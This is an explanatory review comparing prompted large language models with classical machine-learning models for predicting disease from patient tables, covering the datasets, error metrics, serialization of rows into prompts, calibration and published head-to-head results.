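# Prompted language models and classical machine learning for predicting disease from patient tables, and the use of language models in high-recall screening

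## Patient tables, the models that read them and the measures of error

A clinical prediction model uses recorded facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, to estimate whether that person has a disease or will develop one. The established method is to fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. More recently, researchers have written the same facts out as text and given them to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which has not been trained on the clinic's patients. Both methods can give a yes or no for each patient, so researchers can compare their errors on the same people.

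### The table and its label

A clinical table has a row for each patient and a column for each feature, such as age, cholesterol or number of pregnancies. Another column holds the label, which is the answer the model should give, usually 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The criteria for disease differ between tables. In one table the label is based on an X-ray of the coronary arteries, and in another on whether the person remembers being diagnosed by a doctor.

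Detecting a disease that a person already has is a different task from predicting one that will appear in five years, although researchers tend to call both prediction. In detection, the features and the label describe the same moment, whereas in prediction, researchers record the features first and must follow the patients for years to learn the label. Varadharajulu (2025), in *Evaluating Pretrained LLMs as Scalable Diabetes Pre-Screening Tools on Self-Reported Health Data*, points out that a single year of survey data can identify current cases but is a poor basis for predicting future ones.

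The Pima diabetes data, a common test bed for both kinds of model, have been described in ways that suggest two different tasks, detecting current diabetes and predicting its onset. The data come from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK). The original documentation, NIDDK's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), defines the label as whether the patient "shows signs of diabetes", which sounds like detection. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) describes the same label as onset within five years. The glucose values, measured two hours after a sugar drink, favour the later description, because the highest is 199 mg/dl and the diagnostic cut-off on that test is 200. Yet *From Chat to Checkup* (Sakib, Akhand and Abrar, 2025) asked LLMs whether the patient "has diabetes". Taken literally and judged by that test,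 the right answer was no for every woman with a recorded glucose value.

### How the models work

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Fitting the model means choosing the weights b that make the training patients' labels as probable as possible. Anyone can then inspect the weights. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) reproduced a 1986 model of coronary disease in 303 Cleveland patients. Age has a weight of 0.07 per year, so ten more years roughly double the odds of disease (e^0.7 is about 2). Chest pain, coded from 1 for typical angina (pain on exertion caused by too little blood reaching the heart) to 4 for no pain, has a weight of −1.10, so each step away from typical angina cuts the odds to a third.

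A random forest combines many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree splits the patients with one question after another (is glucose above 130? is the patient over 50?) until each group is mostly sick or mostly healthy. Training uses a different random resample of the patients for each tree and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the forest averages their predictions.

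Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees but build them in sequence, fitting each new tree, usually a small one, to the errors left by the earlier trees. XGBoost is a widely used program for this. Several studies add a support vector machine, which separates the sick from the healthy with the widest possible margin.

These classical models get all their medical information from the labelled rows, so researchers keep some rows back for testing. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, for example, Maliha and Kabir (2026) trained four classical models on 80% of a heart-disease table and tested them on the other 20%. Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many other tables, also need labelled rows but don't need retraining.

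A large language model is a neural network with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions. Because a good deal of that text concerns medicine, the model can link high glucose to diabetes without being given the clinic's table. A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Sakib and colleagues wrote each Pima row as a list of names and values, such as glucose 120, body mass index 30.5 and age 33, and asked for a 0 or a 1 in return. This is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no labelled patients. A few-shot prompt puts some labelled patients before the new one. Sakib and colleagues tested prompts with one or three, and Maliha and Kabir tested prompts with 5, 10 or 15. Neither kind of prompt changes the weights, and the examples have an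 effect only while they are in the prompt.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix sorts patients into four cells, according to whether they are labelled as having the disease and whether the model flagged them. For example, if 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, a model that flags 90% of the sick and leaves 80% of the healthy unflagged produces 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 180 false positives and 720 true negatives.

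| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 90 true positives (TP) | 180 false positives (FP) | 270 |
| Model does not flag | 10 false negatives (FN) | 720 true negatives (TN) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the cells:

- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity: TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 90%
- Specificity: TN / (TN + FP) = 720/900 = 80%
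- Precision, or positive predictive value: TP / (TP + FP) = 90/270 = 33%
- Negative predictive value: TN / (TN + FN) = 720/730 = 98.6%

Recall and specificity are calculated from people whose true state is known. A doctor who has just received an alarm does not know the patient's true state, so the useful figure is precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Here two alarms in three are false. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is not very useful because a rule that flagged nobody would reach 90%, while this model reaches 81%.

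Now give the same model 1,000 people of whom 550 are sick. It flags 495 of them and misses 55; among the 450 healthy people it raises 90 false alarms. Precision is now 495/585, or about 85%, while negative predictive value has dropped to 360/415, about 87%. Only the prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease, has changed. With recall r, specificity s and prevalence p, the general rule is

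precision = r·p / (r·p + (1 − s)(1 − p))

In a review of non-invasive heart tests, the cardiologist Pashkow also noted that a test's predictive value is higher in populations where the disease is more common. The example is simplified because it holds recall and specificity fixed. Both may change between the general public and patients at a heart clinic, since the two groups differ in more than how common the disease is.

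Many models return a score, and someone then has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as flagged. Lowering it raises recall and costs specificity. Each threshold gives one operating point, meaning one pair of recall and specificity, and a plot of recall against 1 − specificity across all thresholds is the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). The area under it, the AUROC, has a handy interpretation:

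AUROC = P(a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one) + ½ P(they tie)

Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would average 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of scores within these pairs, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. Nor does it measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% risk. If a model answers only 0 or 1, it has a single operating point, and users cannot adjust its threshold afterwards.

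The F-beta score folds precision and recall into one number:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

F1, the most common version, weights precision and recall equally. In counts, the general formula is (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²·FN + FP), so with β = 3 one missed case adds as much to the denominator as nine false alarms. In the first example F1 is 0.49 and F3 is 0.77. F3 may suit a disease where a miss is dangerous and a follow-up test is cheap, but the weight of nine is a convention that nobody has derived from the actual consequences of misses and false alarms. When disease is common, F3 can also favour flagging everyone, which takes no skill. At 55% prevalence, flagging everyone scores 0.92 and the model above scores 0.89.

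Some papers average recall over the sick and the healthy instead of computing it on the sick alone, and the average can hide a large difference between the two classes. Sakib and colleagues list the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with zero-shot prompts on the Pima data, at 36% accuracy, 61% precision and 51% recall. The file holds 268 women with a positive label and 500 without. All three figures fit a model that flagged 266 of the 268 and 486 of the 500, if precision and recall are class averages. Its recall on the sick alone would then be 99% and its specificity 3%. The random forest's figures in the same comparison fit recall computed on the sick alone, so the two models' recall figures measure different things.

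### Four datasets that recur

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Meaning of label 1 | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 women | 8 | Diabetes by World Health Organization criteria, probably within five years | 35% |
| UCI heart disease, four sites | 920 patients | 13 | More than 50% narrowing of a major coronary vessel | 55% |
| Combined heart data | 1,190 records, 918 without duplicates | 11 | As above | about 53% |
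| US survey (BRFSS), 2015 | 253,680 adults | 21 | Self-reported diabetes or prediabetes | 14% |

The Pima women were all at least 21 years old and lived near Phoenix, Arizona. Their records come from a study of the Gila River Community. NIDDK began the study in the 1960s, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The dataset's entry in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository has since disappeared, and most people now use a copy on Kaggle, a site for sharing data. The documentation lists no missing values, but insulin is zero in 374 rows. That is impossible in a living patient, so it must not have been measured. According to the documentation, a 1988 algorithm, ADAP, reached 76% for both recall and specificity on 192 women after training on the other 576.

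*Diabetes incidence and prevalence in Pima Indians* (1978) reported a rate of new cases 19 times that of Rochester, Minnesota, and found diabetes in 40 to 50% of adults over 35. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* criticizes machine-learning papers on the Pima data for often ignoring how common diabetes is in this population, even though precision measured there will not carry over to populations where it is rarer.

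The UCI heart data come from Cleveland, Budapest, Long Beach and two Swiss hospitals. The headline figure of 303 rows in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) covers only Cleveland. The class counts in Aha's *Heart Disease Databases* (1988) add up to 509 people with disease among 920 across all sites. Prevalence is 46% in Cleveland, 36% in Budapest, about 75% in Long Beach and 93% in Switzerland.

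The figures are so high because of how the patients were selected. Every patient in the source study, *International application of a new probability algorithm* (Detrano, Janosi and colleagues, 1989), was undergoing angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries with injected dye. Doctors had already sent these people for cardiac investigation, and none came from a screening of the general public. By contrast, in IEEE DataPort's *HEART DISEASE DATASET*, drawn from the 2015 US survey, 23,893 of 253,680 people, or about 9%, have heart disease. Even among hospital patients, the formula that Detrano and colleagues derived in Cleveland overestimated the probability of disease by an average of 10% in Budapest and underestimated it by 7% in Switzerland.

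The documentation also contains an error, which Pattabhi reported in November 2026. The chest-pain codes are in reverse order, so the patients listed as "asymptomatic" are those with typical angina. This barely affects classical models, because a category works just as well for them under the wrong name, but an LLM reads the name. When Pattabhi gave three small open models only age, sex and chest-pain type, the wrong names lowered their AUROC by 0.12 to 0.33; with all 13 features, the drop was at most 0.08. Some popular Kaggle copies also reverse the outcome, so that 1 means healthy.

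Siddhartha (2020), in *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)*, merged the four sites with a fifth file called Statlog to reach 1,190 records. Pattabhi matched all 270 Statlog rows to Cleveland patients, so the file adds no new data. The Kaggle user fedesoriano, in *heart failure prediction*, removed 272 duplicates and kept 918 records. Siddhartha's page gives no class counts, but because Statlog leaves out only 33 Cleveland patients, between 52% and 54% of the 1,190 records must have a positive label.

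The largest table comes from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey of adults by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. More than 400,000 people took part in 2015, and the commonly used file keeps 253,680 of them. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CDC Diabetes Health Indicators* (2023) defines label 1 as prediabetes or diabetes, and 35,346 people have that label. The page links to the 2014 survey, but the row count matches the 2015 file. Of the four tables, this one is closest to the general public, but its label is the weakest because interviewers asked whether a doctor had ever told the person that they had diabetes. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes is therefore labelled healthy, so correctly flagging them counts as a false positive.

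## How a prompted language model turns a patient record into a risk estimate

A classical model can use a row from one of these tables directly. An LLM works on text, so someone has to put the row into words, add a question and turn the answer into a number. An invented patient, a 58-year-old man whose doctors suspect heart disease, illustrates these steps.

### From a row to a prompt

In the 11-feature version of the heart data, his row would be:

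`58, 1, 4, 144, 268, 0, 0, 122, 1, 1.8, 2`

A random forest needs nothing more, because training has linked each column to the outcomes of past patients. An LLM without the column names could only guess what the numbers measure. Serialization, the conversion of a row into text, puts the names back and replaces the codes with words. The simplest form is a list:

> age: 58; sex: male; chest pain: typical angina; resting blood pressure: 144 mm Hg; cholesterol: 268 mg/dl; fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl: no; resting electrocardiogram: normal; highest heart rate on exercise: 122; angina on exercise: yes; ST depression on exercise: 1.8 mm; ST slope: flat

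The ST segment is a stretch of the heart trace that tends to sink when the heart muscle gets too little blood. The same facts can also form a narrative:

> A 58-year-old man has typical angina and also gets angina during exercise. His resting blood pressure is 144 mm Hg and his resting electrocardiogram is normal. His cholesterol is 268 mg/dl and his fasting blood sugar is not above 120 mg/dl. On the exercise test, his heart rate peaked at 122 and his ST segment was depressed by 1.8 mm with a flat slope.

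Whoever writes the conversion makes medical decisions. The published documentation lists the chest-pain codes in reverse, so anyone who trusted it would read the 4 in this row as "asymptomatic" and describe a man with classic heart pain as having none. In the Pima data, a zero for insulin should become "not measured".

The instruction comes next, for example: "This patient is about to have an X-ray of the coronary arteries. Does any major vessel have a narrowing of more than 50%? Answer 1 for yes or 0 for no." The first sentence places the man among patients whom doctors have already selected for this X-ray, about half of whom have the disease. Without it, the LLM has no way to distinguish him from a member of the public.

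The prompt can also include medical knowledge, such as the rule that an ST depression of 1 mm or more on exercise suggests a poor blood supply. It can include the fact that 55% of such patients have a narrowed vessel, although that figure must come from labelled patients. A few-shot prompt also includes labelled patients in the same format as the patient being assessed, each followed by the correct answer.

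Finally, the prompt may include an instruction to reason step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The LLM then writes intermediate text before its answer. For example, it might write that a peak heart rate of 122 is low for a man of 58 and that pain on exertion is consistent with a narrowed artery. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can change the answer. Today's reasoning models produce such text without that instruction. For this patient, the answer would probably be 1.

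### TabLLM and the choice of wording

This method goes back to *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022), a paper from MIT and the University of Münster. *TabLLM* turned rows from nine public tables, including the Pima data and the 918-record heart file, into text and added a question after each one, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. Its main model, T0, has 11 billion weights and could read only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly 400 words. T0 is outdated by current standards, and its training tasks included no medical data.

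Hegselmann and colleagues got their "few-shot" results by fine-tuning T0 on the labelled examples, which changed its weights, rather than by putting the examples in a prompt. Only their zero-shot results come from a prompted LLM in the sense used here. The zero-shot AUROC was 0.68 on the Pima data and 0.54, little better than chance, on the heart data.

They suspected that the heart result was so poor because every patient had already qualified for a heart procedure. The reversed chest-pain names may also have contributed, but probably not much, because they had little effect in Pattabhi's tests with all the features.

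They compared nine serializations. A plain template that turned each feature into a sentence of the form "The age is 58" worked best on average for zero-shot use. Its advantage over the list format disappeared after fine-tuning on only eight examples. On a separate set of US insurance claims, the list did slightly better than the sentences.

Descriptions written by another LLM worked worse than either template. GPT-3 added remarks such as "this car is a good choice" to descriptions of cars, and LLM-written descriptions sometimes left features out. Inventing or omitting a patient's symptom is a serious error, so a fixed template is safer even with a better model.

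Hegselmann and colleagues also altered the text to see what information T0 was using. Its zero-shot predictions became much worse when they removed the column names or attached them to the wrong values, and worse still when they consistently swapped the values within each column, for example by replacing one age with another throughout. T0 was therefore using both the names and the values. After fine-tuning on hundreds of examples, it performed nearly as well on the altered text as on the original, because it could learn the new associations from the labels. A prompted LLM whose weights stay fixed cannot correct for a bad description in this way.

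### Getting a number out

The simplest output is a bare label, 0 or 1. It can't rank patients within a group, so the invented patient gets the same label as a man having a heart attack. Because pairs with the same label count as ties, the AUROC of a bare label is the average of recall and specificity.

Token probabilities give a finer scale. Before an LLM writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software can read off the natural logarithms of the probabilities for the two labels, l0 for "0" and l1 for "1", and combine them:

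p = exp(l1) / (exp(l0) + exp(l1))

If l0 is −1.6 and l1 is −0.4 for our patient, the two probabilities are 0.20 and 0.67, so p is 0.67/0.87, or 0.77. The remaining 0.13 belongs to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence, and is not used in the calculation. Hegselmann and colleagues computed their scores this way, with answers such as "Yes" and "No" as the labels.

The result measures how strongly the model favours one answer, which may not match how often such patients are sick. The method also works badly when the model reasons step by step before answering. Once the model has written "this strongly suggests coronary disease", the next token is almost certain to be a 1, so p is close to 1 even if there were doubts earlier in the text.

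A user can instead ask for a percentage. Any chat model will supply one, but it generates the figure as text. Nothing in the procedure ties the figure to observed disease frequencies, and many patients may receive the same round number.

The fourth method is to run the same prompt many times and use the share of runs that return 1 as the score. If seven of ten runs return 1, the score is 0.7. This method is useful with reasoning models because each run can follow a different line of argument. The score is noisy, though. With ten runs, a true share of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.14. The score can also look certain when it is wrong, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a 0 or 1.

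| Output | Possible values | Requests per patient | Available with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Token probability | Practically continuous | 1 | No |
| Percentage in whole numbers | 101 | 1 | Yes |
| Share of votes, ten runs | 11 | 10 | Yes, without control of temperature |

The last column reflects OpenAI's rules for developers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Astra also doesn't accept custom values for temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. So at OpenAI, a researcher who wants to copy TabLLM's scoring can't use the strongest model and must turn off reasoning in a weaker one. Someone who runs an open-weight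 model on their own computer can still read every token's probability.

In October 2026 OpenAI introduced another way to get a risk estimate, the Decisions API, a service built on GPT-6 Luna for questions with a fixed set of answers. One of its answer types, the predicate, estimates the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). In *Release*, Willison (2026) gave it a photograph of two pelicans, asked whether there were any mammals in it and received a probability of 0.0. That answer is sensible, but the API's probabilities still need to be tested on patient data.

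### Calibration and recalibration

The proof would be calibration. A score is calibrated if, among all patients who receive the value p, a share p have the disease:

P(disease | score = p) = p

Of 100 patients with a score of 0.77, about 77 should be sick.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between the predicted probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy:

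Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If our patient has a narrowed artery, his predicted risk of 0.77 adds (0.77 − 1)², or 0.05, to the sum, and if he doesn't, it adds 0.59. Predicting the prevalence π for every patient gives an average score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 55% prevalence and 0.16 at 20%, so Brier scores from groups with different prevalence are not comparable. That constant prediction is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between patients. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor separation, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them made it worse.

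Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its scores afterwards. Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for support vector machines, fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers. For a score s that is already a probability, one usually applies it to the log-odds:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·ln(s/(1 − s)) + b)))

With a = 1 and b = 0, the scores stay the same. If the LLM's scores are too high, fitting might give a = 1 and b = −1.8, which would lower a score of 0.86 to 0.50.

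Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts patients by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower disease rate. For example, if 3 of 10 patients are sick at a score of 0.6 but only 2 of 10 at 0.7, all 20 get a risk of 25%. The method can fit any rising curve, but with few patients it also fits random variation in the sample.

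Beta calibration lies between the two, with three adjustable numbers:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c)))

When a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. When they differ, the curve can bend more at one end than the other, which suits a model that overestimates high risks but estimates low ones accurately. Both formulas fail at scores of exactly 0 or 1, where a logarithm is undefined, so users first have to change a score such as the pelicans' 0.0 to a value slightly inside that range.

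All three methods need labelled patients, because the scores alone don't show whether a score of 0.86 corresponds to a risk of 86% or 40%. Fitting two or three parameters takes fewer labels than training a whole model, but a handful is not enough. Even with 50 patients scoring near 0.86, of whom 20 are sick, the 95% confidence interval around the observed rate of 40% runs from about 26% to 54%. None of the methods corrects a bad ranking. Platt and beta curves that rise throughout keep the patients in the same order, and isotonic regression does too, except that it can give patients with different scores the same risk estimate.

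### A test on patients with bleeding in the brain

In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in July 2026, Kuo, Chen and colleagues examined whether an LLM's stated probabilities can serve as risk estimates. They used records of patients who had entered intensive care with bleeding in the brain to predict death in hospital from 18 features recorded at admission, such as the pupils' reaction to light. An XGBoost model was trained on 1,016 patients. In March 2026 the researchers gave the records of the other 435, of whom 86 died, to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and used four different prompts to ask for a probability between 0 and 1 for each patient.

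| Model and prompt | AUROC | Recall at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Deaths among patients scored 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 58% | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-5.3, zero-shot | 0.874 | 97% | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-5.3, few-shot | 0.861 | 99% | 38% | 28% |
| GPT-5.3, step by step | 0.868 | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3, few-shot and step by step | 0.864 | 90% | 67% | 40% |

The LLM ranked patients fairly well for a model that had never trained on this hospital data, but it did worse than XGBoost under every prompt. Kuo and colleagues did not analyze calibration and warn that their results are not direct evidence of miscalibration.

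The last column, calculated from recall, specificity and the number of deaths, nevertheless shows that the high scores under all four prompts were much too high to be read as risks. If the scores were calibrated, at least half of the patients with a score of 0.5 or more would have died. With the zero-shot prompt, about 237 patients scored that high, so at least 118 deaths would be expected, but there were 83. The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible, because the instruction asked for a "relative" likelihood of death.

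Kuo and colleagues also looked for a better threshold for each prompt. They name the Youden index (recall plus specificity minus 1) as their criterion and report thresholds from 0.74 to 0.88 for the LLM and 0.16 for XGBoost. But by their own figures, the index is higher at a threshold of 0.5 for three of the four prompts. With few-shot examples and reasoning, for example, the index is 0.57 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.50 at the reported threshold. The reported thresholds are the points where recall and specificity are about equal, at roughly 75% each for the LLM and 83% each for XGBoost.

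The same point on the curve can fall at 0.74 under one prompt and 0.88 under another. A hospital that recalibrated its LLM and later reworded the prompt would have to collect outcomes and recalibrate again.

The design limits what the comparison of prompts can show. The researchers acknowledge that the labelled examples, all patients who had died, could easily have raised the scores. They also submitted all 435 patients in a single batch for each prompt, so a patient's score could depend on who else was in the file.

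Kuo and colleagues also asked the LLM to rank the 18 features by importance. Its rankings correlated modestly with those computed from XGBoost, at 0.32 to 0.47. The LLM ranked the patient's best movement response near the top, whereas XGBoost hardly used it. The LLM's ranking may still be medically sound, since a classical model can ignore a useful feature when others carry the same information.

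A stated ranking is also weak evidence of what influenced the scores. Hegselmann and colleagues examined this more directly by fitting a logistic regression to the LLM's predictions. When T0 predicted death from insurance claims, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) had the largest weight. Patients with that diagnosis actually died at 2.7 times the rate of others.

### Repeating the same prompt

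A trained random forest always gives the same row the same score, but an LLM usually draws its tokens at random, so our patient might get 0.7 on one run and 0.6 on the next. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not measure this variation. Li and Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on each of 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis, using interview records and imaging reports. The model assessed each patient's WOMAC score, which measures symptoms by questionnaire, and the grade of joint damage on X-rays, and predicted both for six months later.

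The three runs agreed closely but usually not exactly. The intraclass correlations for the two measures were 0.982 and 0.965, where 1 means perfect agreement. All three runs gave exactly the same value for only 35 of the 111 patients (31.5%) on one measure and 7 (6.3%) on the other.

Both can be true because the intraclass correlation compares two kinds of variation:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between runs)

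Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 15 points across patients and 2 points across repeated runs on one patient. The correlation between two runs is then 225/229, or 0.98, but three runs on the same patient would give the same whole number only about 2% of the time. Differences of that size hardly matter on a long scale until a threshold turns the score into a decision, when a patient close to the threshold may be flagged in one run and cleared in the next.

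Group averages can hide this completely. The share of correct six-month X-ray grades looked stable, staying between 66.7% and 68.5% from run to run.

DeepSeek's predictions of symptom scores six months later were off by 5.9 to 6.6 points on average, compared with 3.9 for a physician. Assuming that no patient's score would change was more accurate than DeepSeek, with an average error of 5.4. DeepSeek did much better on patients' current state, agreeing with the physician on the diagnosis in 105 of 111 cases. An LLM that describes a patient's current state well may therefore add nothing to a forecast.

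### What a prediction costs

A forest of 500 trees, each about ten levels deep, makes some 5,000 comparisons per patient. A laptop can score all 253,680 people in the US diabetes survey in well under a minute. An LLM with ten billion weights needs about five trillion arithmetic operations just to process a 250-token prompt, roughly a billion times as many operations as the forest needs per patient.

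The cost gap is smaller and depends mostly on how much the model writes. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. With 250 input tokens and five output tokens per person, Luna could label the whole survey for about $7. Sol, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning per person, would cost about $2,700, and ten votes per person would raise that to nearly $27,000. According to Willison, the Decisions API charges Luna's input price and nothing for output, so using it for the survey would cost under $7.

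Even the most expensive of these options costs about ten cents per person, much less than a blood test. The main expense of a random forest is collecting the labels to train it, and each label in the heart data required an angiogram.

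## Direct comparisons when the classical model has ample training data

When a clinic has hundreds or thousands of labelled patients, a classical model trained on them outperforms a prompted LLM in most published comparisons. Its lead in AUROC ranges from practically nothing to almost 0.4, and depends at least as much on the task as on the choice of LLM.

### Small public tables

Sakib and colleagues compared six LLMs with a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine on the Pima diabetes data. They trained the classical models with default settings on 80% of the rows and tested them on the remaining 154 women, whereas the LLMs' scores are consistent with testing on all 768. When F1 is averaged across classes for every model, the forest (0.741) and logistic regression (0.733) both beat Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google (0.725). The paper reports that Gemma beat the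 classical models, but it compares Gemma's class-averaged F1 with a score of 0.673 for the forest that is not averaged across classes.

Working backwards from the published figures also gives each model's recall and specificity:

| Model | Labelled examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | – | 76% | 69% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | – | 75% | 67% | 80% |
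| Support vector machine | – | 73% | 56% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 | 72% | 79% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 65% | 94% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 74% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 71% | 69% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 74% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0 | 73% | about 60% | about 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 42% | over 99% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-2B | 0 | 35% | 100% | under 1% |

Given three examples, Gemma and GPT-4o have nearly the same operating point as the forest. The forest's accuracy on 154 patients has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so its lead of less than two points is not evidence of a real difference. ADAP did about as well in 1988, so the eight features may not contain much more information. The smallest models flagged almost everyone, and Llama-3.2-2B classified only one of the 768 women as negative.

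Gemini's reported F1 of 0.47 is too low to be an average over two classes at 73% accuracy, so the explanation Sakib and colleagues give, a tendency to predict the majority class, does not account for it. The figures fit an average over three classes, which software would compute if a few of Gemini's answers were something other than 0 or 1.

In *Evaluating ChatGPT for Disease Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o did slightly better on the same table, with 77.1% accuracy from five labelled examples. It reached 83.7% on the Cleveland heart data. The paper trained no classical model on the same rows and instead cited published accuracies as high as 98.8% on the Pima data, which come from different splits and data cleaning.

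The gap looks much larger on the combined heart data. Maliha and Kabir report 92.9% accuracy for a random forest on 238 test patients and 66.7% for GPT with a zero-shot prompt. They tested GPT on only 30 patients, so 66.7% means 20 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 81%. The table also contains 272 duplicates, so some test patients were probably in the forest's training data, which would give it an unfair advantage.

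### Forecasts over several years

Predicting a disease years ahead is usually harder than recognising one from test results. *Can Large Language Models Logically Predict Myocardial Infarction?* (Zhi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used data from UK Biobank, a study of half a million British volunteers aged 40 to 69. The researchers selected 316 people who had a heart attack after joining and 374 who did not. They described each person's symptoms, habits and medical history in text and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for a risk score from 0 to 10. ChatGPT reached an AUROC of 0.62 and GPT-4 0.69. The four classical models scored between 0.76 (random forest) and 0.79 (decision tree and support vector machine).

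GPT-4's AUROC fell to about 0.60 when Zhi and colleagues supplied the facts in stages, beginning with basic information and symptoms. They call this method "chain of thought", which is not the term's usual meaning. Llama, Mixtral and two medical LLMs scored 0.60 to 0.62, but the researchers had fine-tuned these models on the same descriptions, so these are not results for prompted LLMs. All of these LLMs are now several generations old.

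Markus and Seinen ran a cleaner test in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, using the standard software of OHDSI, an international network for research on health records. Their first group was 30,985 people aged 55 to 85 from the records of Dutch general practitioners, 2.3% of whom developed dementia within five years. The second group was 9,109 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, 6.8% of whom developed heart failure or had a stroke. The features were age, sex and 47 yes-or-no items, such as asthma or a prescription for steroids.

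The classical model was LASSO regression, a form of logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Markus and Seinen trained it on 75% of the patients and gave the remaining 25% to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open LLM. They defined the patient group, the outcome and the five-year period in the prompt and asked for a probability to two decimal places.

LASSO outperformed the LLM on both tasks by about the same margin, scoring 0.841 against 0.742 for dementia and 0.779 against 0.684 for heart failure or stroke. With thousands of test patients, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. LASSO was also much better calibrated. The LLM gave many patients the same few probabilities, and its scores correlated only moderately with LASSO's (0.53 to 0.55).

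### Hospital records

The least favourable results for LLMs come from Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One was predicting whether an inpatient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other used triage data from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, to predict whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours.

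For the classical model, Brown and colleagues used CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, with default settings. They trained it on nine-tenths of the patients and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating the test group until every patient had a prediction. The full datasets held 28,880 and 393,576 records. The LLMs received a random 1,500 patients from each, written as lists of feature names and values. In a second condition, the prompt also included five labelled patients, chosen where possible for their similarity to the patient being assessed.

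| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |

Answering "50%" for every patient gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever the prevalence, so GPT-4's probabilities for discharge were no better than that constant answer. GPT-3.5 had a good Brier score for intensive care (0.060), but its AUROC was close to chance. A model can get both results by giving nearly everyone a low risk when the outcome is rare.

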